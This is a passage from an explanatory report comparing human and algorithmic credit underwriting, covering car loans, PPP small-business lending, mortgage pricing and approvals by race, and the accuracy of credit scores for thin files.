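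The other explanation is that underwriters had reasons to make loans that were bad for the lender. According to Indarte, the lender paid them about $41 per contract on average, plus a quarterly amount based on how their loans performed. It also required an exception and a higher rate when a loan to a high-risk borrower exceeded 125% of the car's value. A higher rate makes a bid less likely to win, so an underwriter who wanted the contract had a strong reason to keep the loan just under 125%.

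Human underwriters' loans clustered just below 125%. Jansen and colleagues compared loans at 124.5% to 125% with others between 122.5% and 127.5%. Among the human underwriters' loans, those just below 125% were 6.5 percentage points more likely to default within three years than the others. Among the algorithm's loans, they were about 1.5 points less likely to default. The algorithm's loans were also more profitable than the human underwriters' loans, by 2.3 points in the comparison group and 7.5 points just below 125%.

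Indarte doubted that the two explanations are separate, since complex loans may also be the easiest to manipulate. She suggested checking whether staff set loans close to the 125% line more often when the loans were complex than when they were simple. The distinction matters to lenders because better pay rules could fix an incentive problem without automation.

Part of the gain came from higher interest rates. Rates on machine-underwritten loans were 0.44 percentage points higher overall, and 0.29 points higher for borrowers with the same recorded characteristics buying similar cars. On a five-year loan of $15,000, a rise from 18.7% to 19.1% adds nearly $4 a month, or about $220 in total. That is 1.5% of the loan if the borrower makes every payment, but many borrowers default or repay early, so the higher rate probably explains less than half of the machine's 2.7-point lead. The rest comes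 from fewer defaults and better recoveries. These can benefit borrowers too, if machine underwriting moved people into loans they could repay and did not just select different people.

### An earlier change: credit scoring in 2001

Car lenders had made a similar change a decade before. Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2009), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending*, studied a company that sold and financed used cars for people with low incomes or poor credit. Until June 2001 it did not look at credit bureau records. Dealership employees asked about income, work and family, and every buyer had to put down at least $600. The company then began pulling bureau files and scoring each applicant with its own algorithm. Profit rose by about $1,000 per loan, on an average loan of about $9,000.

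The scores predicted repayment well. In the first year, 50.3% of the borrowers whom the algorithm rated safest repaid in full, compared with 30.5% of those it rated riskiest. The company could not use the scores to vary its interest rates, which averaged close to 30% and were already at or near the legal caps, so it varied the down payment and the choice of cars instead. Low-risk applicants could borrow more and buy newer cars, and at such high rates the larger loans were very profitable. The minimum down payment for the riskiest applicants rose to as much as $1,500.

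Einav and colleagues estimated from later data that each extra $100 of required down payment made an applicant two to three percentage points less likely to buy. If that held over the whole range, raising the requirement from $600 to $1,500 would cut the chance of a purchase by 18 to 27 points, when only about 40% of applicants bought a car. Defaults among high-risk borrowers fell because many people likely to default no longer got a car.

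This compares one year with another, and the number of applicants fell by 12% in between, so it is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. The company also gained new information and a formula at the same time, whereas in the later experiment the staff and the machine both worked from applicants' files. The gain of $1,000 per loan mostly reflects the value of bureau records to a lender that had worked without them.

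Khoei cites a 2024 study of high-risk mortgages by Gao, Yi and Zhang as evidence that algorithmic underwriting can extend credit to risky borrowers without raising defaults. Whether these borrowers gain or lose from automation depends on how well the old process served them. The used-car company had required the same minimum down payment from everyone, which was generous to the people most likely to default.

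### Race and small-business loans

Loan officers can usually see an applicant's name and address, and may infer race from them. A formula that uses neither cannot treat two otherwise identical applicants differently. To measure how much this matters, researchers need to separate officers' behaviour from real differences in credit risk. The American government's pandemic aid to small firms happened to make that possible.

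Under the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), private lenders made more than $800 billion in fully government-guaranteed loans. Each loan was a fixed share of the firm's payroll, and the other terms were the same for everyone. Lenders had no credit risk to assess, but they had far more applications than they could process and had to choose whom to serve. In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) used names and locations to predict the race of the owners behind 4.2 million of these loans.

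Fintech lenders, which had the most automated systems, made 17.4% of the loans but 53.6% of the loans to Black-owned firms. Black-owned firms received 26.5% of fintech loans, 6.2% of loans from the four largest banks and 3.3% of loans from small banks. Differences between the firms explain much of this. Lenders' fees rose with loan size, and many Black-owned firms needed small loans that were worth making only if processing was cheap. Many were also in areas with few bank branches. Black-owned firms were 40 percentage points more likely than other firms to have borrowed from a fintech lender, and 12.1 points more likely after controlling for loan size, location, industry and similar factors.

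A further comparison comes closer to showing cause and effect. Some smaller banks handed their processing to a software provider partway through the program. Their share of loans to Black-owned firms rose by 6 percentage points, from 4.4%, compared with similar banks that did not. With controls for the type of loan and firm, the rise was 4.3 points.

The other comparison uses about 280,000 completed applications that Lendio, an online marketplace, routed to banks and fintech lenders almost at random. At fintech lenders, Black-owned firms were as likely as other firms to get a loan. At conventional lenders, they were 3.9 percentage points less likely to get a loan from that lender and 5.8 points more likely to get no PPP loan from any lender.

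Howell and colleagues think racial prejudice explains part of this. Lenders bore no credit risk, so they had no financial reason to use race as a clue to repayment, and automating a bank had a larger effect in places with more anti-Black animus, which the study measured with data such as racially biased Google searches. That evidence is indirect, because nobody observed the officers' decisions. One coauthor works for Ocrolus, a firm that digitises documents for lenders and supplied some of the data. The larger limitation is that these systems, which Howell and colleagues call process automation, checked payrolls and identities and did not predict default, so the results are little evidence of how an algorithm that estimates risk would treat the same firms.

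### Race and mortgage rates

Mortgage lenders price risk, but someone else often bears it. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored enterprises (GSEs), guarantee many loans, and the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures others, mostly for borrowers with small down payments or low credit scores. In *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) used these guarantees to compare borrowers who posed the same risk to the lender. Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly higher rates, at a total cost of more than $450 million a year. The gaps at fintech lenders were similar to those at other lenders on GSE loans, but smaller on FHA loans made from 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinancings in 2018 and 2019.

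The results published in the 2022 article are more modest than the usually quoted ones from a 2019 working paper by Bartlett and colleagues. The working paper put the price gap at 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) on home purchases and 3.6 on refinancings, and the yearly cost at $765 million. It found that fintech lenders discriminated 40% less than face-to-face lenders, and found no discrimination in their approvals. It also estimated that discrimination had caused 0.74 to 1.3 million rejections between 2009 and 2015. The 2022 abstract has no estimate of rejections, and the article's finding on GSE loans contradicts the idea that algorithms generally shrink price gaps.

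Economists also disagree about what the gaps mean. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, describe a dispute over discount points, upfront fees borrowers can pay for a lower rate. If White borrowers buy points more often, they will have lower rates on average even when a lender offers everyone the same choices. Neil Bhutta and Aurel Hizmo argued in 2021 that this may account for the apparent gaps on FHA loans. Zhang and Willen replied that differences in choice cannot explain everything, because lenders also offered some groups worse combinations of rate and points.

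An algorithm can charge minority borrowers more without any data on race. It might charge more where customers rarely compare lenders, for example, and minority borrowers would then pay more if they get fewer quotes. Bartlett and colleagues would count that difference as unlawful because it has nothing to do with creditworthiness. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev, economists at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, say differences in shopping can widen price gaps that are not necessarily discriminatory.

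### Race and mortgage approvals

Mortgage approvals can be used to directly compare human and algorithmic decisions on the same applications. A loan officer collects the documents, and the lender enters the details into a government-run automated underwriting system, which recommends whether to approve the loan. The system is not allowed to use race or neighbourhood. Lenders often apply stricter standards, so the final decision can differ from the recommendation.

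In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) used confidential federal data to study mortgage applications that had gone through automated underwriting systems. In 2018 and 2019, lenders denied about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for White applicants. Black applicants' credit scores were over 40 points lower on average, and the automated systems recommended approval for them less often. After controls for the system's recommendation, credit score, debts, down payment and other risk factors, lenders denied Black applicants 2 percentage points more often than White applicants, and Hispanic and Asian applicants about 1 percentage point more often. A study of lending in the early 1990s, by Munnell and others, had put the comparable gap at about 8 percentage points for Black and Hispanic applicants.

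In the 2024 version of their paper, Bhutta and colleagues argue that even the remaining gap overstates the bias. Among applicants who looked alike in the researchers' data, the race-blind systems still approved minority applicants less often, so they must have been responding to something missing from that data, such as savings. The researchers then rated each lender's strictness by how often it denied White applicants with given characteristics. Strict lenders had the largest unexplained racial gaps, and the most lenient had gaps close to zero. This is the pattern we would expect if minority applicants were weaker on the unseen factors and strict lenders gave those factors more weight.

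Lewis-Faupel and Tenev reached a different conclusion from the same years of data. They asked how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the gaps. They found that a factor as closely linked to race and to the lender's decision as the credit score could explain some of the difference in prices, but not the difference in approvals. Both findings could be right if several unrecorded factors act together. The evidence from the automated systems is more direct, because it shows that such factors exist and do not depend on a loan officer's opinion of the applicant. But it assumes that the systems measure risk correctly, and a model that isn't given applicants' race can still misjudge a racial group, a possibility Coots and colleagues tested in their audit of a fintech platform.

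Bhutta and colleagues found no clear sign that the unexplained gap in denials was smaller at fintech lenders, where applicants meet nobody, as it should be if human bias were still a major cause of denials. They also found unexplained interest rate gaps of only 1 basis point for Black borrowers and 2 for Hispanic borrowers, or $1 to $2 a month on a $200,000 loan. These results differ greatly from those of the small-business program, but mortgage lending had less left to automate. Mortgage lenders had used automated recommendations for years, under close legal scrutiny, while small banks in 2020 were choosing among a flood of applications with no rules about whom to serve first.

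Newer tools could reverse the gain. Bowen, Price, Stein and Yang gave large language models real mortgage applications, varying the applicant's race and credit score. According to the abstract quoted in Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending*, the models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical ones. According to the article's headline, the disparities can be eliminated.

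### Automated car loans in the pandemic

The car-loan experiment ran in calm years. To see what happens in a shock, Khoei used public records of securitised car loans, which show whether a person or a system made each decision. The records cover 23 large lenders, 12 of them finance arms of car makers.

Lenders do not randomly assign applications to algorithms or staff, so Khoei looked for credit scores at which a lender's use of automation jumps. Suppose a lender automates most applications with scores above 700 and sends most of the others to staff. Applicants at 699 and 701 are nearly identical, but different decision-makers usually handle them, so a difference in their default rates suggests that the decision-maker affected the outcome. Khoei made this comparison for loans made before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

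Before the pandemic, automated and human decisions at these thresholds led to similar default rates. Afterwards, automated loans defaulted significantly more often than those that staff had approved. The difference in recorded income and employment between the two groups of borrowers had not changed, but staff were making smaller loans, for shorter periods and for a smaller share of the car's value, while the models' terms stayed much the same. Khoei suggests that staff foresaw layoffs in the worst-hit industries and distrusted credit scores that payment holidays had inflated, though the data don't show their reasons.

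The thresholds are at fairly high credit scores, so Khoei also compared whole lenders. Loans from fully automated lenders did worse after the pandemic began than loans from lenders that used both methods, especially among borrowers with low incomes, low scores or large loans relative to the car's value. In the earlier experiment, the algorithm had outperformed staff by the widest margin on these same kinds of borrowers. The comparison of lenders is less reliable than the one at the thresholds because fully automated lenders may differ in other ways.

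Interest rates on automated loans also rose relative to those on the other loans, mostly for borrowers with low incomes or low credit scores. Khoei interprets the increase as the lenders' way of covering the extra risk, and adds that the higher rates may have caused some of the extra defaults. The increase also shows that managers could change what the automated systems charged. They could presumably have lowered the maximum loan size too, so the people supervising the models may be partly responsible for the failure.

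### Information outside the file

Economists use "hard information" for what a lender can record and send elsewhere, such as a credit score. Soft information is what an employee learns by dealing with someone, such as the reason for a missed payment. Einav and colleagues describe a theory, from Jeremy Stein and others, that lenders lose soft information when they rely on hard information, because a local manager gains nothing by finding out more about an applicant if headquarters decides by formula.

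Before the used-car company adopted credit scoring, some of its dealerships were far more profitable than others, mainly because fewer of their borrowers defaulted. If the managers of the profitable dealerships had simply been better judges of risk, scoring should have brought the others up to their level. Every dealership improved, but the differences between them hardly narrowed. This suggests that the best managers were skilled at something else that the formula did not replace, perhaps persuading people to keep paying.

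Some evidence favours the officers more directly. An economist reported, in an article republished by the World Economic Forum (2014), that loan officers added value despite their biases, even alongside an automated model that used more than 700 data points about each borrower. Khoei cites a 2016 finding by Iyer and others that soft information matters most for people with low credit scores. In the car-loan experiment, however, staff did worst with low-score borrowers.

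The difference may lie in how much the staff could learn about the borrower. Underwriters at the car lender did not meet the buyer, and dealt with a dealer who wanted the sale to go through. A banker who has known a shop owner for years can judge the borrower better. Indarte likewise questioned whether the result applies to small-business loans, where more of the relevant information is missing from the file.

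Loan officers also affect whether applicants complete their applications. Bhutta and colleagues found that lenders often attributed otherwise unexplained denials of minority applicants to incomplete applications or unverified information. They note that some officers may give these applicants less help, and cite a 2022 study by Frame and others in which minority applicants were more likely to complete an application when they had a minority loan officer. An online form treats all applicants alike, but it doesn't replace an officer's follow-up about missing documents.

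Lenders can use both algorithms and loan officers. Costello and others found in 2020 that human discretion somewhat improved machine recommendations, according to slides by Jansen and colleagues. Lenders that used both methods sent more car loans to staff after the pandemic began, but Khoei found that the shift was small because their underwriters were already busy and hiring more took time.

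## Who moves up and who moves down when the model becomes more flexible?

When a lender that already automates its decisions replaces its scorecard with a more flexible model trained on the same data, some applicants look safer and others riskier. Fuster and colleagues explained why this must happen, then used mortgage records to see which racial groups moved in each direction. They concluded that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain than White and Asian borrowers. A later study of credit bureau files came close to the opposite conclusion, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies compared.

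### Why better predictions create losers

Take two models fitted to the same past loans, each of which makes its squared prediction errors as small as it can. The flexible model can reproduce any pattern that the simple one can, and others besides. Each person's new estimate is the old one plus a change:

new estimate = old estimate + change

Across all borrowers, the change averages zero. Both models must match the overall default rate, because a model whose estimates were too high on average could cut its errors by lowering them all. The change is also uncorrelated with the old estimate. If people with high old estimates tended to move up further, the simple model could have cut its own errors by stretching its estimates apart, and the fitting process has already done as much of that as helps. So the variances add:

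variance of new estimates = variance of old estimates + variance of the change

Fuster and colleagues call this a mean-preserving spread. Unless the two models agree about everybody, some people's estimates go up and others' go down. In the invented pool of 4,000 applicants, the scorecard's estimates were 4%, 4%, 10% and 10%, and the tree's were 2%, 6%, 12% and 8%. Both sets average 7%, but the variance is 9 for the scorecard and 13 for the tree. The difference of 4 is the variance of the changes in the estimates.

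Suppose a scorecard gives two applicants each a 6% probability of default, and a better model gives one 3% and the other 9%. With a 5% cost of funds, the break-even interest rate under the scorecard is 11.7% for both. Under the better model, it falls to 8.2% for the first and rises to 15.4% for the second. A lender with a risk cutoff of 8% would approve both using the scorecard but refuse the second using the better model.

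Under the scorecard, the safer applicant subsidized the riskier one. At 11.7%, the lender expected to earn 8.4% on the safer loan and 1.6% on the riskier one, which averages out to its 5% cost of funds. The better model ends that subsidy. It also raises the average of the two rates slightly, from 11.7% to 11.8%, because the break-even rate rises at an increasing pace as risk grows.

This result applies only to models fitted to the same population. If the old model was fitted to data from other people or other years, it may have been wrong about everyone, or about a whole group, and replacing it can change the average prediction as well as the spread.

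### Flexibility and triangulation

The spreading result doesn't tell us who moves up and who moves down. Fuster and colleagues describe two ways a model that doesn't use race could still raise one racial group's estimates. An invented example shows how similar the two look from the outside.

Suppose two groups of equal size, A and B, take out small, medium or large loans. People with medium loans default at 4%, and people with small or large loans at 8%. A scorecard that gives loan size a single weight estimates 6% for everyone, because it can't capture risk that falls and then rises with loan size. A decision tree estimates 4% for medium loans and 8% for the rest. If 90% of group B has small or large loans, and only 10% of group A does, switching from the scorecard to the tree raises group B's average estimate to 7.6% and lowers group A's to 4.4%.

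Small and large loans may be riskier whoever takes them, which would explain these default rates. If so, the tree's pattern is real, and group B loses because more of its members take such loans. Fuster and colleagues attribute this kind of effect to flexibility.

The other possibility is that loan size has nothing to do with repayment. Members of group B default at 8.5% whatever they borrow, and members of group A at 3.5%. Small and large loans then default at 8% only because group B takes most of them. The tree has reconstructed group membership from loan size, which is called triangulation. Its estimates are the same as before, but they are now wrong for individual borrowers. A member of group A with a large loan is charged for an 8% default risk when the actual risk is 3.5%.

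A regulator would want to know whether triangulation or flexibility explains the gap, because triangulation means the model is in effect using an illegal variable by inferring it from others, while under flexibility the lender could close the gap only by giving up accurate information about risk. In a VoxEU column on an early draft of their paper, Fuster and colleagues add that even under flexibility, historic injustice may be why a group has the riskier combination of income, wealth and debt.

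A researcher can tell the two apart by giving the models the group label. If group membership is the real cause, a scorecard with the label will reach 8.5% and 3.5%, and a tree will not improve on it. If loan size is the real cause, the scorecard with the label will reach only 7.6% and 4.4%, and a tree will still be needed to reach 8% and 4%.

### The test on US mortgages

Fuster and colleagues linked federal records of mortgage applications, which include applicants' race, to data on how the loans performed. Their sample contains 9.4 million mortgages of under $1 million made from 2009 to 2013, which lenders kept or sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. They counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell 90 days behind within three years. Their fit statistics imply that about 0.74% of the loans defaulted.

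Fuster and colleagues compared a logistic regression with a random forest, whose raw scores they adjusted to match observed default rates. Both models received the borrower's income and credit score, the size of the loan relative to the value of the house (the loan-to-value ratio), and about a dozen details such as the loan's purpose, length and state. The logistic regression had a separate weight for each 20-point band of credit score, each $25,000 band of income and each five-point band of the loan-to-value ratio, so it could follow curves in any one of these variables but could not find effects that depended on combinations of them. The researchers fitted both models on 70% of the loans and tested them on the rest.

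The forest's advantage was modest. The share of variation in defaults that the model explained rose from 2.8% to 3.2%, in addition to the small rise in AUC already described. XGBoost gave similar results.

The effect on individuals was less even. In the early draft, about 65% of White and Asian borrowers got a lower default estimate from the forest than from the logistic regression, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers. In the published article, the gap between these groups is closer to 10 points, and more than half of every group gets a lower estimate. If 65% of borrowers get a lower estimate and the average stays the same, estimates for the other 35% must rise by almost twice as much, on average, as those for the 65% fall.

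To separate flexibility from triangulation, Fuster and colleagues started with the logistic regression without race and improved it in three steps. They added race, then let the other variables' weights differ by race, and finally switched to a random forest that included race. The table shows each step's share of the total improvement on three measures of accuracy. Precision is the share of predicted defaults that actually occur.

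| Measure | Adding race | Letting weights vary by race | Switching to the forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 6.3% | 2.0% | 91.7% |
| Precision | 9.1% | 22.4% | 68.5% |
| Variation explained | 3.4% | 4.4% | 92.2% |

Race accounts for about 8% of the improvement on two of the measures and 31% on the third. These figures are best read as upper bounds on triangulation, because race was added first and was therefore assigned any improvement that race and flexibility could both explain. When Fuster and colleagues added flexibility first, race accounted for between 6% and 10%.

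The forest could have reconstructed race to some extent. When trained to identify Black and Hispanic borrowers from the same variables, it did slightly better than the logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.753 against 0.749. But race added little to the prediction of default once the other variables were in the model. Including it in the logistic regression raised the AUC from 0.8569 to 0.8573.

This is good evidence that the gain in accuracy came from flexibility, but weaker evidence about the racial gap. Judging by the fit statistics, Black and Hispanic borrowers made up about 7% of the sample, so a model could misjudge many of them without much effect on accuracy across 9.4 million loans. The answer may also differ for other lenders. Coots and colleagues audited a fintech platform and predicted that a model with access to race and gender would lower the approval rate for Black borrowers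 by over 3 percentage points and charge them more. The platform's own model, which used neither, had evidently not fully inferred race despite its extra data.

### Approvals and interest rates in a simulated market

A higher default estimate matters to a borrower only if it changes the offer. Fuster and colleagues therefore built a simple model of a competitive mortgage market, in which each lender charges the rate at which it just breaks even. If L is the loan, P the default probability, R the interest rate and ρ the lender's cost of funds, the condition is:

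(1 + ρ) × L = (1 − P) × (1 + R) × L + P × recovery

This formula adds the money a lender gets back by selling the house to the earlier break-even formula. It sets recovery at 75% of the home's value, or the amount owed if that is less, minus 10% of the loan for expenses. On an $80,000 loan against a $100,000 house, the lender recovers $67,000. Default therefore costs a mortgage lender much less than it costs a lender without collateral, so differences in risk produce smaller differences in rates.

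P also depends on R, because a larger payment is harder to keep up. For some applicants, each increase in the rate adds so much risk that the simulated lender can't break even at any rate, so it turns them down.

The next table compares outcomes under the two models. It gives rates as percentage-point differences from the market average, and the last two columns show how widely rates vary within each group.

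| Group | Approved, logistic regression | Approved, forest | Average rate, logistic regression | Average rate, forest | Spread of rates, logistic regression | Spread of rates, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.4% | 93.3% | −0.108 | −0.123 | 0.274 | 0.322 |
| White non-Hispanic | 90.3% | 91.1% | −0.083 | −0.090 | 0.296 | 0.356 |
| White Hispanic | 85.6% | 86.4% | −0.031 | −0.008 | 0.333 | 0.414 |
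| Black | 77.7% | 79.3% | 0.022 | 0.060 | 0.365 | 0.461 |

The forest approved slightly more people in every group. The approval gap between White and Black borrowers shrank from 12.6 to 11.8 points, while the gap between White and Hispanic borrowers stayed at 4.7. Approvals rose even though more Black and Hispanic borrowers than White ones looked riskier under the forest, because it moved more people below the risk cutoff for approval than above it.

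The average gap in interest rates between Black and White borrowers, by contrast, widened from 0.105 to 0.150 percentage points. On a $200,000 loan, that increase adds about $90 a year in interest. Rates also varied more within every group, with the largest increase among Black borrowers.

The price gap widens partly because the newly approved borrowers are risky and pay about a point above the market average. But it also widens among people whom both models approve. In that group, Black and Hispanic borrowers paid 0.06 points more than White and Asian borrowers under the logistic regression and 0.09 points more under the forest.

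These numbers assume that every lender uses the same model and makes no profit. They also depend on the standard industry schedule that Fuster and colleagues used to convert three-year default rates into lifetime ones. Because lenders charge riskier borrowers higher interest rates, the researchers had to separate the effect of the rate on default from the borrower's existing risk. They estimated the rate's effect using only fully documented loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, where lenders had less private information to act on. They then scaled the estimate down because it was about 1.7 times the causal effect found in earlier research.

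The more serious limit is that the sample, as in other simulations on past loans, includes only borrowers who received a mortgage and leaves out applicants whom lenders refused. A simulated approval rate of 78% therefore means that the model would have refused 22% of the people whom real lenders accepted. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also took on the default risk of many of these loans, so real lenders had less reason to price that risk as finely as the simulation does. The direction of the price effect is more believable than its size.

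### A study in which disadvantaged groups gain

In *Credit Scores*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) compared a widely used commercial credit score with a machine learning model that combines a neural network and boosted trees. Both aim to predict whether a consumer will fall 90 days behind on any debt within two years. They used 79 variables from the credit bureau Experian's files on a random sample of a million households.

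They trained a model on one quarter and tested it on the quarter two years later, so a lender could have made the same predictions at the time. This is a stricter test than a random split. They repeated it for every quarter from 2006 to mid-2016, which gave 26 million predictions. The average AUC was 0.856 for the score and 0.906 for the model.

Because a credit score only ranks people, Albanesi and Vamossy also ranked consumers by their model's estimates. They split this ranking into the industry's five risk bands, with the same share of consumers in each band as under the score, and found that the model put 41% of consumers in a different band than the score did. That figure was highest for near-prime consumers (scores of 601 to 660), at 70%.

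Near-prime consumers defaulted at a rate of 22.4%. The model moved 38% of them to the riskier subprime band, and 35% of those people defaulted. It moved 28% to the safer prime band, and 7% of those defaulted. Another 30% stayed in near-prime, with a default rate of 18%. These differences in repayment show the spreading result in real data.

Being placed in too low a band can make it harder to get credit. Among people who had recently applied for a credit card, 17% of subprime consumers got one, compared with 30% of near-prime and 34% of prime consumers, after adjustment for age, location and period. Albanesi and Vamossy caution that lenders would change their terms if they all adopted a new score, so a consumer who moved from subprime to near prime would not necessarily get the treatment near-prime consumers get today.

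They then measured how many percentiles each group moved in the ranking. One percentile corresponds to about 5.5 points of credit score. The table gives each group's average change relative to everyone else, first for the full sample and then for a smaller sample of mortgage holders.

| Group | AUC, credit score | AUC, machine learning | Change in rank, full sample | Change in rank, mortgage holders |
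|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-income fifth | 0.735 | 0.855 | +4.5 | +3.0 |
| Under 30 | 0.824 | 0.881 | +2.3 | +2.4 |
| Minority | 0.802 | 0.881 | +1.0 | −1.1 |

Among low-income consumers, the gains went mainly to those who repaid. Albanesi and Vamossy's regression implies that those who did not default rose by about 6 percentiles, while those who did fell by less than one. They describe the fall as 7 percentiles, but that is the difference between the two groups.

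### Where the disagreement comes from

The two studies used different baselines. Fuster and colleagues compared two models fitted to the same loans, so only flexibility changed. Albanesi and Vamossy compared a model that they refitted every quarter with a credit score whose owner keeps its inputs and training period secret. That score may have been out of date. Its accuracy dropped after the 2008 recession, while the new model's improved. If the score was wrong about a whole group, any competent refit would have helped that group, even without a more flexible model.

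Some evidence counts against this explanation. Zhao and Cochran's logistic regression, fitted to recent accounts, predicted no better than a commercial score, which suggests that refitting alone does little to improve prediction. But they studied people who had just opened an account, so their result does not settle the question.

The variables probably matter more. The mortgage models received the credit score as a single number. If the score penalises a short credit history too heavily, the forest had little chance of undoing the penalty, because it did not have the history itself. Albanesi and Vamossy's model worked from the underlying file. Length of history accounts for about 8% of the variation in its rankings, compared with the 15% that the industry publishes for the score. New credit and the mix of account types also count for half as much as they do in the score. The industry's figures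 come from marketing material, so the comparison is rough. These factors hold back people who are new to credit. In the lowest-income fifth, 93% had a thin file, defined broadly as less than ten years of history or fewer than three types of account, compared with 39% of everyone else.

Researchers disagree about whether a flexible model can make up for uninformative credit files. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) attribute much of the inequality to files that contain less information about minority and low-income applicants, a problem that a better formula does not fix. Albanesi and Vamossy found that their model was nearly as accurate on thin files as on thick ones, while the credit score was much less accurate on thin ones.

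The populations differ too. Albanesi and Vamossy studied everyone with a credit file, 18.4% of whom went on to default by the study's definition. Nearly 8% were already 90 days behind on a debt when the model scored them. The model was therefore partly ranking people whom most lenders would refuse anyway, and moving up within that group may never get them a loan. Fuster and colleagues studied people who had just passed a lender's checks when lending standards were strict. Average credit scores in that study ranged from roughly 730 to 770 across racial groups.

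Albanesi and Vamossy's result for minorities reversed among mortgage holders, in a sample of 756,179 observations matched to federal mortgage records. These borrowers tended to rank about 5 percentiles lower under the model than under the credit score, and Black and Hispanic borrowers fell about one percentile further. Albanesi and Vamossy think the reason is that a mortgage raises a person's credit score by improving the mix of accounts, which matters less in their model. Results split similarly by credit score, with consumers below prime gaining about 3 percentiles on average and prime consumers losing about 2. Young, low-income and minority consumers with prime scores did not gain on average either.

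The race data also changed between the two samples. The full sample, in which minorities gain, counts people as minority if they live in a ZIP code where more than half of residents are Black or Hispanic, because credit files do not record race. The mortgage sample, in which minorities lose, uses the race on the borrower's own mortgage record. The two studies agree on the direction of the effect for minority mortgage borrowers. The gains for young and low-income people are better supported because they appear in both samples. Fuster and colleagues reported results only by race, so their study does not test these gains.

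Other comparisons show no single pattern either. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) reports that researchers found in 2021 that moving from logistic scorecards to machine learning on a large UK dataset raised accuracy without systematically worsening fairness for any type of group. In Zhao and Cochran's simulations, the racial gap in approvals narrowed at a strict cutoff and widened at a loose one.

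The last difference is that Albanesi and Vamossy measured rank and had no data on interest rates, while Fuster and colleagues measured prices. A group's average rank can improve even as its average interest rate rises. Suppose a scorecard estimates a 6% default risk for each of ten members of a group, and a better model estimates 5% for nine of them and 15% for the tenth. The group's average risk is unchanged, but its average rank improves if most other applicants fall between 5% and 6%. At break-even prices, the nine members' interest rates fall from 11.7% to 10.5% and the tenth's doubles to 23.5%, which raises the group's average to 11.8%. Albanesi and Vamossy would correctly record a gain in rank for this group, and Fuster and colleagues would correctly record higher and more widely spread prices.

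## Do scores and models misjudge the risk of particular groups?

A credit score can be noisy for a group, with risk estimates that are much too high for some members and much too low for others. It can also be miscalibrated, with estimates that are too high or too low for the group as a whole. Noise mainly hurts the group's safest members, because lenders cannot tell them from the riskier ones. Underestimating a whole group's risk makes its loans cheaper than its repayment record justifies, while overestimating it makes them more expensive. Researchers have found both errors in American credit data, sometimes for the same groups.

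### Noisier scores for minority and low-income applicants

Blattner and Nelson, in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured the noise in VantageScore 3.0, a credit score developed jointly by the three national credit bureaus. They linked TransUnion's credit reports on 50 million consumers to property records and a marketing database, and inferred race from names and addresses. They compared minority mortgage applicants with other applicants, and the lowest-income quarter of applicants with the rest.

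Nobody can observe how rejected applicants would have repaid a mortgage, so Blattner and Nelson tracked applicants' other debts. More than 90% of applicants had some other loan. The researchers counted applicants as having defaulted if they fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity line within two years of applying, whether or not they got the mortgage. Among approved applicants, this measure was highly correlated with default on the mortgage.

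The score's AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for other applicants, and 9% lower for low-income applicants than for higher-income applicants. The gap for minority applicants was about 0.054, three times the AUC gain Zhao and Cochran found from replacing a scorecard with machine learning.

### Why a better formula cannot fill a thin file

The gap could arise because a formula fitted mostly to White and better-off borrowers predicts default less accurately for other people. It could also arise because the credit files of minority and low-income applicants contain less information that predicts default.

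To test the formula, Blattner and Nelson built their own models from the credit reports of 364,979 mortgage applicants, using logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost with up to 219 variables. They trained a separate model for each group, so that a late payment, for example, could count for more in one group than in another. In another test, they gave the groups equal weight in training so that the larger group could not dominate. Neither change narrowed the accuracy gap much. The separate models also used similar variables in similar ways, which suggests that a given fact in a credit file means about the same thing whoever the borrower is.

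Differences in the number of accounts and the default history in applicants' files explained more, together accounting for 46% to 53% of the accuracy gaps. The score's AUC was 0.72 for applicants with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. The AUC was also 0.72 for people with a severe past default and 0.82 for people with no past default, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have a severe one.

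Most of the remaining gap appeared among people with clean records, for whom the score has to predict a first default. One possible reason is that some people miss payments to lenders who do not report to the main bureaus. Blattner and Nelson tested this by adding payday-loan records to their models, but the gap did not shrink. Another possible reason is that minority and low-income workers may have less stable incomes, which would make their defaults harder to predict from any past record, but the evidence for this is only suggestive.

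A thin file limits every model, because two people with identical files get identical estimates. Suppose 100 applicants each have a single credit card, opened 14 months ago and always paid on time. Fifty of them have a 2% chance of default and the other fifty a 14% chance. The best estimate any formula can produce is 8% for all 100, so a lender with a 5% cutoff rejects all of them, including the fifty safe ones. The decision tree in the pool of 4,000 applicants could beat the scorecard because the files recorded who had opened a new account, but these files contain no further information to separate the two groups.

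The problem can also perpetuate itself. A rejected applicant does not get the loan that would have added to their credit file, so the next lender has just as little information. Blattner and Nelson call this credit score hysteresis, after the economists' term for a temporary condition that becomes self-sustaining.

Albanesi and Vamossy find that better algorithms can narrow the gaps in accuracy between groups. Under the commercial credit score they studied, the AUC, a measure of accuracy, was 0.062 lower for minority consumers than for others. Under their machine learning model, it was 0.029 lower. For the lowest-income fifth, the gap was 0.132 under the credit score and 0.053 under the model. They also estimated that if minority consumers had the same mix of thin and thick files as everyone else, accuracy would improve by 0.019 for the credit score and only 0.004 for their model.

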